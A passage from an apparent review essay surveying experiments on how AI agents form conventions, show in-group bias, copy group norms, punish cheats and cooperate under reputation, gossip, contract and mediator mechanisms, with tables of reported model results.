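where m is that label's lead (its share minus the other's) and tanh is a standard S-shaped function. The number β measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent. If 60% of agents support a label, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then chooses it about 60% of the time, so the lead does not grow. With β = 2 the figure is 69%, and the majority snowballs.

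Even when everyone else agrees, an agent with β = 2 picks the other label 1.8% of the time, which produces about one dissenter in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. To reach unanimity in a reasonable time, β has to exceed about half the natural logarithm of N, or roughly 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Part of the apparent limit on group size therefore comes from defining success as unanimity, since a group of 1,000 in which 982 agree still has a workable convention.

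But β also fell in larger groups for most models. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that unanimity becomes impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000 agents. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the limits are probably out of date.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) tested whether the limit on group size comes from size itself or from the difficulty of reading a long list. GPT-4o followed a strong majority at every group size but followed a narrow one less reliably as the list grew. When the prompt also stated how many agents supported each label, both the decline and the limit disappeared. Two newer reasoning models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, had no limit even without the tally.

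Itkin's conclusion that the limit is one of perception may not be quite right, because GPT-4o could identify the more common label in groups of any size when asked to do only that. De Marzo and colleagues also found that models counted about equally well in long and short lists. GPT-4o could apparently find the majority but did not reliably use it when asked for a preference. The agents already had all the information they needed, and adding a one-line summary was enough to remove the effect of group size. The summary may also have drawn attention to the majority.

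Population size also affects which convention wins. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied agents settling on one of two words. According to City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, larger populations converged more predictably in every case, but the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Early chance swings matter less in a larger population, so small shared biases decide the result. These biases can be hard to see in advance. Llama agents asked individually to choose between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but populations of six or more settled on "gay".

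So growth can make a convention more certain without making it better. In an interview for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo also cautions that the experiment found only a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Following a majority is easy because every agent can do the same thing.

### Fitting actions together

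Many joint tasks require agents to do different things. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player picks a number and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players cannot communicate or see one another's choices. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much. All players want the same total, so nobody gains by defecting.

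The table shows the average number of rounds groups needed to solve a game when they knew the size of the error. The models had instructions to reason step by step, and unsolved games count as 15 rounds.

| Players | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

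Both AI agents and people did worse in larger groups, where more members react to the same feedback and their corrections can conflict. If a group of ten has a total that is 20 too low and every member adds 20, the total ends up 180 too high. The total would be right if each member added 2, or if one added 20 while the rest did nothing, but they have no way to decide which to do.

People partly solved this by keeping their numbers fixed. In the largest groups, 19% of them did so throughout a game, which left the others with fewer changes to adjust to. No language model ever did this. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of an error, while groups of language models overshot, adjusting by 139% of it. People also improved over successive games much more reliably than the models did.

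These were older models, and the best nearly matched people, so the gap may have closed. The effect of group size will probably last longer because it comes from the task, in which players again see only a total. Wu and Xiao found a related problem in a simulation where each agent copied the majority among itself and four others. When those four were neighbours on a ring, populations of more than about 30 became permanently split into separate camps. When agents sampled from the whole population, even populations of 100,000 reached consensus.

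### Size or lost information

For population size, the evidence points clearly to lost information and lost contact. The neatest test comes from an open-source library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, on which Wu and Xiao tried out their method. One strategy they examined, Grudger, cooperates until its partner defects. When players had a fixed number of turns to divide among all their opponents, matches grew shorter as the population grew. Grudger's payoff advantage per turn fell from 0.55 with 6 players to 0.09 with 24, and by 48 players it had become a disadvantage of 1.58. When every match stayed the same length, its advantage rose from 0.30 with 6 players to 0.57 with 96. The strategies were the same, and growth in the population did no harm once partners kept meeting often enough. (All of these values matched predictions made in advance, although the library's results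 involve no chance, so this checks the reasoning more than it tests the world.)

Better information would only partly solve the problem of group size. It would not raise a contributor's small return in a group of 64, and the group would still need a way to penalise only the free-riders. Willis and colleagues changed the payoffs and the usefulness of the information together, so their results cannot show how much each contributed to the collapse. Separating the two effects would require running the same games with named players, and running a version in which each contributor's return stays constant as the group grows.

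## In-group bias and norm-following in AI agents

The argument about scale concerns human dispositions, which AI agents may not share. A language model may pick up human habits from the writing it learns from, but its developers then train it further to be helpful and fair. Researchers have tested in-group bias more than the other dispositions. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are", and found a human-like tendency to favour insiders and disparage outsiders. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Bias*, models that developers had tuned with human feedback were less hostile to outsiders. Because completing a sentence differs from deciding whom to help, later experiments gave models choices to make.

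### Favouritism from a meaningless label

Many of these experiments copy the minimal-group design that the psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced in 1970. The experimenter sorts people into meaningless groups and asks each person to divide rewards between two others. People still tend to favour their own group.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 64 AI agents in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. The agents divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options. In one version, the middle option gave each recipient 12 points. When the recipients came from different groups, the average choice was close to an option that gave the insider 15 points and the outsider 9. When they came from the same group, agents stayed near the middle option.

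The bias disappeared when researchers told agents the other group was human, but it came back when false information in an agent's profile or memory led it to doubt this. The default behaviour is more reassuring than the paper's title suggests, but it depends on agents believing that the other group is human, which they often cannot check.

Group labels also affect how often models adopt their peers' answers. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven peers. Models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and 7.6% when they belonged to another group. When the groups had the meaningless labels "Blue" and "Green", models switched to the other group's answer only 4.2% of the time. Models did not significantly discount a majority of humans. In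 a similar experiment, people switched 32% of the time without labels, 58% with in-group peers and 8% with out-group peers, so being in the same group as the peers increased switching much less in models than in people. Most of the difference between groups disappeared when models reasoned step by step before answering.

In Lee (2026), *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, 20 agents interacted for 500 turns. On each turn, one agent chose how to treat a randomly selected peer, for instance by complimenting, cooperating with or criticising it, and each action changed their trust in one another by a fixed amount. The simulations used six small open models. When group labels were hidden, no bias developed. When the labels were visible, agents based on each of the six models treated members of their own group better than outsiders. By the end, they also trusted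 them more, by 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The agents mostly gave insiders more compliments and outsiders more neutral responses, without becoming more hostile to outsiders. An auditor who counted friendly and hostile actions without checking who received them would therefore have missed the bias. The gap in trust was still growing at the end, partly because, under the simulation's rules, friendly acts raised trust on both sides and agents saw their current trust scores.

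### When giving costs something

In most of these experiments, an agent gives up nothing by favouring an insider. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether this matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and, for the main tests, three Claude models. In the basic set-up, eight agents belong to two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between one insider and one outsider, and the agents involved receive a record of who gave what to whom. Each agent then makes several separate decisions, some with this history and some without it.

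Chen compared a free version of the task, in which agents had to give all ten points away, with a costly version, in which they could keep points for themselves. The table shows favouritism, measured as points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider. The history columns show how much the ten rounds added to the effect of the label.

| Model | Label alone, free | Label alone, costly | Added by history, free | Added by history, costly |
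|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve OpenAI models showed a large label effect in the free version. Their median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when agents could keep points. History became more important, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 models. It had seemed unimportant in the free version largely because agents already gave most of the points to insiders based on the label alone, which left little room for more favouritism.

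The wording of the free task also encouraged extreme choices. More than half of agents' decisions gave one recipient everything, but that share fell to 25% when Chen deleted a sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way. Bias also fell at least slightly in all six models in Lee's simulations when agents could use the most valuable friendly actions only twice in every ten turns.

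Part of Chen's contrast comes from measuring favouritism in points. Without a history, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, depending on the model, and an agent that keeps 8 can favour someone by at most 2. With a history, most models kept no more than 2.8. In one variant of the task, agents without a history kept about four points and still showed a label effect of 2.6, which means they split the other six roughly 4.3 to 1.7. The label therefore influenced how agents divided their gifts more than the costly columns suggest, and part of the effect of history was that agents gave more.

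Results also depended on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but nine stronger models showed a substantial effect under all four wordings.

### Copying the group

A shared history might make agents loyal to their group, or it might only show them how members behave. To find out which, Chen replaced the real history with four invented ones. In the first, each group favoured itself. In the second, everyone split points evenly, and in the third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The fourth was like the first, except that the insider now asking for points had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The table shows how much the agent favoured the insider in the costly task, with labels hidden.

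| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

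In all 15 OpenAI models, favouritism was small or absent after an even history and reversed when the agent's own group had favoured outsiders. Group loyalty would not produce that reversal, so Chen concludes that agents copy the behaviour they have observed.

The last column sets in-group bias against direct reciprocity. The 11 stronger OpenAI models rewarded the outsider who had treated them well, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. Showing the labels shifted some mid-sized models, including GPT-4.1, back towards their own group.

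A test of live agents can make a model that follows others look committed to fairness, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. Astra split points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds, but every Astra agent had started by splitting evenly, so they had all seen only even splits. Astra's favouritism was 5.0 when the invented history showed only other agents favouring their own groups, and 0.2 when it showed only Astra's own past favouritism. This is good evidence that Astra was following others and not just continuing a pattern in its own replies.

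Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. Claude Opus 5.5 copied its group's generosity to outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism towards insiders, so conformity is not universal among recent models.

For a model like Astra, fairness and favouritism both resemble conventions in a coordination problem, because each persists once everyone follows it. Testing the model only among copies of itself could therefore give false reassurance about how it would act in a population where favouritism was already the norm. However, Chen's invented histories are only a stand-in for such a population.

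People can also respond more to conduct than to labels. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, 2026) had groups of three people and a bot play a repeated shared-project game, and described the bot as either human or AI. The 236 participants adjusted their contributions to the group's, and the description made no detectable difference. However, they saw only the group's total, so they could not tell what the bot had done.

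### Bias towards strangers

Chen's results show in-group bias between strangers, contradicting the premise that it needs familiar partners. When agents had to choose between two labelled newcomers who had never interacted with anyone, a history of favouritism led them to prefer the one from their own group. On GPT-4.1 mini, history increased favouritism by 3.5 points between strangers and 3.8 points between familiar peers.

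Chen also gave familiar peers new names. With labels visible, the new names made no difference in 11 of 15 models and little in the rest. With labels hidden, favouritism disappeared in 14 of 15. Agents thus need to recognise either the individual or the label to show favouritism.

This kind of bias could therefore survive in populations too large for direct reciprocity. An agent needs to see some examples of how groups treat each other, but it doesn't need to meet the same partner twice. GPT-5.6 Terra reached its maximum bias after two rounds. In tests of GPT-4.1 mini with 4 to 18 agents, the effect of the label alone did not change with the size of the society. The effect of history fell from 6.0 to 3.5 points as the society grew, which Chen attributes to the difficulty of inferring group membership from names. Eighteen agents is still a small society, and members of a very large one might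 see different conduct and so copy different norms.

In-group bias does not necessarily sustain cooperation across a large population, because biased agents still withhold help from outsiders, as they do in evolutionary models of ethnocentrism. But agents that copy what they see can also learn to treat strangers and group members equally if others do so, so how agents behave early on may matter more than how many there are.

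Bias can also grow out of familiarity. *Emergent in-group bias* describes simulated robots that remember each partner and use past encounters to decide how willing they are to interact with it. The robots came to favour some partners over others without any labels. This form of bias should weaken as agents re-encounter each other less often.

A bias in individual agents does not necessarily divide the population along the same lines. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models 100 agents that exchange opinions, come to trust those they agree with and learn from those they trust. Even without group bias, the population split into two camps that were unrelated to the agents' group labels. When some agents overestimated how much they agreed with their own group, the camps either remained unrelated to the labels or lined up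 with them, depending on how strong and how common the bias was. With a strong enough bias, agents trusted their own group whatever its members' opinions. As in the word-choice experiments by Flint and colleagues, testing agents one at a time would not reveal which outcome to expect.

### How much survives better controls

The most serious objection to this research is that models may recognise the experiment and supply the expected result. The 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulations from 350 papers against six standards. The standards require agents to have varied profiles, interact and keep memories. Agents' instructions must not push them towards the result, and agents must not be able to guess the study's purpose. Researchers must also check claims about human-like behaviour against data on real people. At least 91% of the studies failed one or more of these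 standards. Six recent models identified a study's purpose from its instructions 65% of the time, and about 84% for social dilemmas and other strategic games.

The audit also reran five experiments with better controls. In one, models had appeared to follow their peers after reading how many had chosen each answer. When they had to learn their peers' views through discussion, the effect shrank and sometimes disappeared. In another, relationships between agents had appeared to fit a well-known theory about friends and enemies. The share of relationships that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to infer who was friendly with whom. Some results held, though. For example, agents still formed networks in which a few members had many more friends than the rest, even when they could no longer see how many friends each member had.

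These results weaken the evidence from the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Soffer and colleagues. The first used a famous test that is probably in the models' training data, and the second put peers' answers directly into the prompt, much like the original herd experiment. Chen's reversed favouritism is harder to explain this way, because a model reproducing Tajfel's findings would favour its own group whatever that group had done. However, a model could still infer that it should continue the pattern in the invented history.

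An experiment that a model recognises is poor evidence about people. It may still be evidence about AI agents, which may also read summaries of their peers' choices at work and respond to them in the same way. It is less certain whether a bias found in an obvious game would appear in ordinary work, where nothing in the prompt suggests a test of group loyalty.

### Learning to enforce norms

Researchers studied norm-following in AI agents before language models became common. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning, in which agents start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Eight agents at a time gathered berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 berry types was poisonous and, after 100 steps, cut the value of later berries to 1 point. The delay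 made the cause hard to discover.

In some versions, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. Other agents saw an offender change colour and could hit it with a beam. The offender then lost 35 points, and the punisher gained a net 15 points. An agent that hit an innocent one lost a net 20 points.

The agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries only when eating them was taboo. They first became better at punishing violations and then ate fewer of the forbidden berries. Adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry helped them avoid the poison more reliably and made them less likely to start punishing agents that had broken no taboo, probably because it gave them more practice at recognising and punishing offences. But the extra taboo also led to more punishment, which reduced earnings, so the group earned more overall only in the middle of training. In tests with six to ten players, the benefit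 tended to increase with group size but peaked at eight.

The experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule without understanding its purpose. It does not test the main difficulty in models of punishment, which is that agents have reason to leave punishing to others. The agents here had no such reason, because the environment supplied the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded correct punishment.

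Later work removed some of this help. In 2021, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues, including Köster, designed agents that learned what their group disapproved of by watching whom others punished. The researchers still rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group.

Language models can follow norms without any such reward during the experiment. Chen had one member of a group cheat, then let the others give up a point to publicly disavow the cheat. With 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, at least 96% of agents did so. Claude Haiku 4.5 always did, but Sonnet 5.5 did only 12% of the time and Opus 5.5 never did. Disavowal is a weaker sanction than peer punishment because it damages the cheat's standing without taking points away. With nearly every OpenAI model, agents also stopped giving points to the cheat but treated the rest of the group much as before.

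How often the models sanctioned a cheat depended on how the rest of the group responded. When the others excused the cheat, the disavowal rate fell to 44% for GPT-4.1 and 8% for o3. When the others condemned the cheat, some of the stronger models were also less likely to pay to disavow the cheat, which resembles second-order free-riding.

Agents also reacted strongly to mistreatment by their own group. After two members had targeted an agent for five rounds while the rest went along with it, most agents kept nearly all their points in later decisions. A public reprimand from the rest of the group restored favouritism towards the group more than an apology or the return of the stolen points did. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism eventually reached 9.3 after a reprimand, 6.9 after repayment, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if nobody did anything. This fits Chen's account, because an agent can learn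 from a reprimand what the group regards as acceptable.

### Four moral dispositions in competition

The experiments above examined dispositions that models already had or learned. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigned dispositions to agents and tested which ones lasted. The agents, based mainly on GPT-5 mini, lived in a simulated hunter-gatherer society where they could hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have offspring that inherited their disposition. Universal agents helped everyone, reciprocal agents helped those who helped in return, kin-focused agents helped relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody, including their own young. Each run started with two agents of each type.

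The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection strongly disfavours selfishness and that universal and reciprocal morality give the most stable results. The first claim has more support, since selfish agents survived in only 4 of the 20 runs. But when food was plentiful, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones. Kin-focused agents did best in that setting, partly because they accepted help from universal agents while saving their own surplus for relatives. Each of the other settings had only four runs, so a lead of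 three to two there depends on a single run.

The setting with hidden types is most relevant to the argument about scale. Reciprocal agents had to judge others from their behaviour and sometimes mistook a helper for a selfish agent, whereas universal agents didn't need to judge others and survived every time. This fits the premise that reciprocity works less well when information is poor. It is weaker evidence that helping everyone is a safe alternative, because selfish agents in these runs quickly revealed themselves through aggression and died out. The final population in the baseline runs averaged about 12, so selfish agents soon ran out of agents that didn't know them, but in a population of thousands they could keep finding new victims.

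## Mechanisms tested for sustaining cooperation among AI agents

The designer of a multi-agent system cannot choose every agent's disposition, because some users will tell their agents to consider only the user's interests. But the designer can change the situation the agents face, for instance by letting them fine one another, publishing records of their actions or enforcing agreements between them. Researchers have tested all of these mechanisms, mostly in very small populations.

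### Punishment that pays the punisher

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, used reinforcement learning to train groups of five agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents played ten rounds with a partner in each of 2,000 episodes, and could punish after every round. Under direct punishment, the two players decided whether to punish each other, while under third-party punishment, randomly chosen agents outside the pair decided. In some versions, agents also chose their partners with the help of a public reputation score. The score rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator.

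Each punishment took 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher, but agents received a bounty for punishing a defector. When the bounty was 7, punishers lost 3 points overall, so agents never learned to punish and cooperation collapsed in all six versions. When it was 12, punishers gained 2 points overall, and agents learned to cooperate in all six.

Partner choice made no difference with the smaller bounty. It should have helped, because a punisher with a good reputation could attract more partners, but this benefit may have been hard to learn because it came later and depended on other agents' choices. When agents had reputations but no punishment or partner choice, they all ended up defecting.

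This is good evidence that learning agents will enforce a rule if they are rewarded for it, but the bounty does not solve second-order free-riding. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare the larger bounty to legal systems that let enforcers take an offender's property. But the offender lost only 3 points, so at least 9 of the bounty's 12 points had to come from somewhere else. In a real system, someone would have to fund the bounties and check that each target had defected.

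Third-party punishment produced slightly more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most. But direct punishment led to a higher collective reward than third-party punishment, because direct punishers learned to stop punishing cooperators and third-party punishers never fully stopped.

Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated the versions with partner choice in populations of up to 30. Cooperation emerged at about the same rate at every size, and third-party punishment worked slightly better in larger populations. Increasing the population did not remove any of the conditions that punishment needs, since agents still played in pairs, faced the same number of potential punishers, and could see an accurate reputation score for everyone else. Dasgupta and Musolesi also cite an experiment by Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021) in which third-party punishment promoted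 cooperation among up to 128 learning agents.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Language models start with habits from their training, so they may punish without having learned that punishing benefits them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend a token to add one token to another member's total or remove three from it. Agents' names changed every round, so no agent could later reward or punish a particular agent for what it had done.

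Each agent earned 40 tokens per round if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed everything. In the table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
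| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

All five reasoning configurations contributed less than the four other models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are worse at cooperating. But frequent free-riding came mainly from the two o1 models, and o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning settings, so the results do not show that more reasoning always means less cooperation. These models are also old by now.

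Punishment reduced the earnings of the groups that used it. Each token spent on punishment lowers the group's total by four, whereas a token spent on a reward goes to another agent and leaves the total unchanged. GPT-4o agents never punished, and they earned almost exactly the 48.2 tokens per round that their contributions would produce without sanctions. The contributions of o3-mini agents on the high setting would have produced 47.5 tokens without sanctions, but these agents earned only 37.0, less than if they had neither contributed nor punished.

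People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used 1.66 punishments per reward, a far higher ratio than any of the models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not run a version without the sanctioning group, so their results show what the models chose but not whether sanctions raised contributions.

### Reputation supplied by the experimenter

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test of whether language models develop indirect reciprocity. It compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Twelve copies of one model played a donation game for 12 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Donors could give away any part of their resources, and the recipient received double the amount given. Before deciding, a donor saw how much the recipient had given in its previous turn as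 donor, how much that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

The richer half of the agents then survived into the next generation. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations. In five runs per model, average resources grew substantially only among Claude agents, and only in three of their runs. GPT-4o agents gave less over time in all five runs.

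The Claude runs that succeeded began with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, while the two that failed began at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society whose initial donations fall below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. That would fit the theory that repetition turns a dilemma into a coordination problem, but five runs are too few to locate a threshold.

In another version, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents became richer and Gemini agents poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, which explains much of their loss. Claude agents punished in only 0.06%, or roughly four times across all five runs. With so few punishments, their gain must have come from the threat of punishment or from chance.

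Information about earlier partners also seemed to matter. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the small improvement among Gemini agents disappeared. A donor with the longer history can sometimes tell that a recipient gave little because its earlier partner had been stingy.

### Gossip written by the agents

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that earlier reputation systems for language models either gave agents central access to other agents' interactions, as Vallinder and Hughes did, or included altruistic agents from the start. In their system, after each encounter, the recipient writes a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

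The main test used nine copies of one model in a donation game where helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. Every pair met once, for a total of 36 encounters, and each agent was the donor in four of them. The instructions described agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No gossip, no fixed end | Gossip, no fixed end | Gossip, announced last round |
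|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows whether agents respond to incentives. If all the agents know which round is last, they have no reason to help in that round, and therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Most of the models stopped helping, including all four that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models. The researchers conclude that such models cooperate when doing so benefits them, which explains these results better than a general tendency to free-ride.

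With no fixed end, an agent alternates between giving and receiving. If d is the weight it places on the next round relative to the current one, continued cooperation is worth

−1 + 5d − d² + 5d³ − … = (5d − 1)/(1 − d²).

If an agent refuses to help and everyone then refuses to help it, it gets 0. Helping is therefore worthwhile if d is at least c/b, which is 1/5 here. The experiment set d at 0.99.

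This condition does not depend on population size, because every message goes into a permanent log that everyone can read. This gossip works more like a public record than like the word of mouth in Wu and Xiao's simulations, which lost its effect as the population grew.

The proof also assumes that recipients report honestly, although they gain nothing by doing so. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of dishonest reports by adding two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two defectors, partly because they compared the messages with their own experience.

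Results were less consistent in a second game, in which five agents met in pairs and both players chose at the same time. DeepSeek's model with reasoning on still cooperated every time, but Llama 4 Maverick cooperated 17% of the time. The instructions may also have helped produce the main result, because they come close to explaining the strategy to the agents. They told donors that a permanent public message would follow, and the rules added that future partners might act on it.

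### How contracts and mediators change the payoffs

Punishment and reputation depend on other agents to respond, and they may not. Binding arrangements determine in advance what will happen. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two such arrangements, contracts and mediators, with repetition and reputation.

Under a contract, players pay each other depending on what they do. For example, two players in a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3 could sign a contract under which each player who helps collects 2 from the other. The table shows one player's payoff.

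| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Help, no contract | 2 | −1 |
| Refuse, no contract | 3 | 0 |
| Help, with contract | 2 | 1 |
| Refuse, with contract | 1 | 0 |

The contract changes the better choice from refusing to helping, by a margin of 1 in each case, whatever the other player does. In general, a payment of t raises the payoff from helping by t relative to refusing, so helping is better whenever t exceeds its cost, c. If both players help, their payments cancel out, so the only cost of a contract that everyone obeys is enforcement. The players also don't need to trust each other or meet again.

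A mediator is a third party that acts for the players who delegate to it, under a rule they know in advance. In the same game, the mediator could help on behalf of both players if both delegate, and refuse on behalf of the delegating player if only one does. Both players then get 2 if they both delegate, but a player who acts alone when the other delegates gets 0 at best. Delegating is never worse than refusing to help, and it is better if the other player delegates too.

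Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, though repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, since agents can reject every contract and ignore every mediator. The proof therefore does not show which mechanism will work best in practice.

### Four mechanisms compared

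Tewolde and colleagues tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They told each agent to maximise its own points, and matched the models in every combination. In repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% the result if everyone cooperates. The last column also includes a price-cutting game and an investment game, each for two players.

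| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 players | Shared project, 3 players | Average of four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 32% |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 36% | 10% | 23% |
| Repetition with the same partners | 77% | 33% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 80% |

The first two columns allow a small test of group size. In both games, the threat to stop cooperating permanently deters a defector if the chance of another round is at least 50%, so repetition gave players equally strong incentives to cooperate. Yet repetition had less than half as large an effect with three players as with two. Martínez-Martínez and Normann found a similar decline among people when incentives stayed the same. Part of the difference may come from the models' familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma,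 which is probably very common in their training data.

Contracts, under which only defectors pay, were no less effective with three players than with two. Mediators were less effective with three. A mediator that cooperates only if every player delegates to it fails when one player does not, and GPT-4o and Qwen often chose not to delegate.

Reputation was much less effective here than gossip was in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. The benefit of helping was only twice the cost in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with five times in their experiments. The population also included different models, whereas Zhu and colleagues' main test used copies of a single model, which are more likely to interpret a record the same way. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so a few defectors could give many others a bad record. They also cooperated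 less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, which is the opposite of indirect reciprocity.

More information made reputation less effective, whereas Vallinder and Hughes found that more information helped. In a further test, reputation worked better when another round was less likely, contrary to theory. These results suggest that many of the models were not using records strategically, even though they often gave strategic reasons for their choices.

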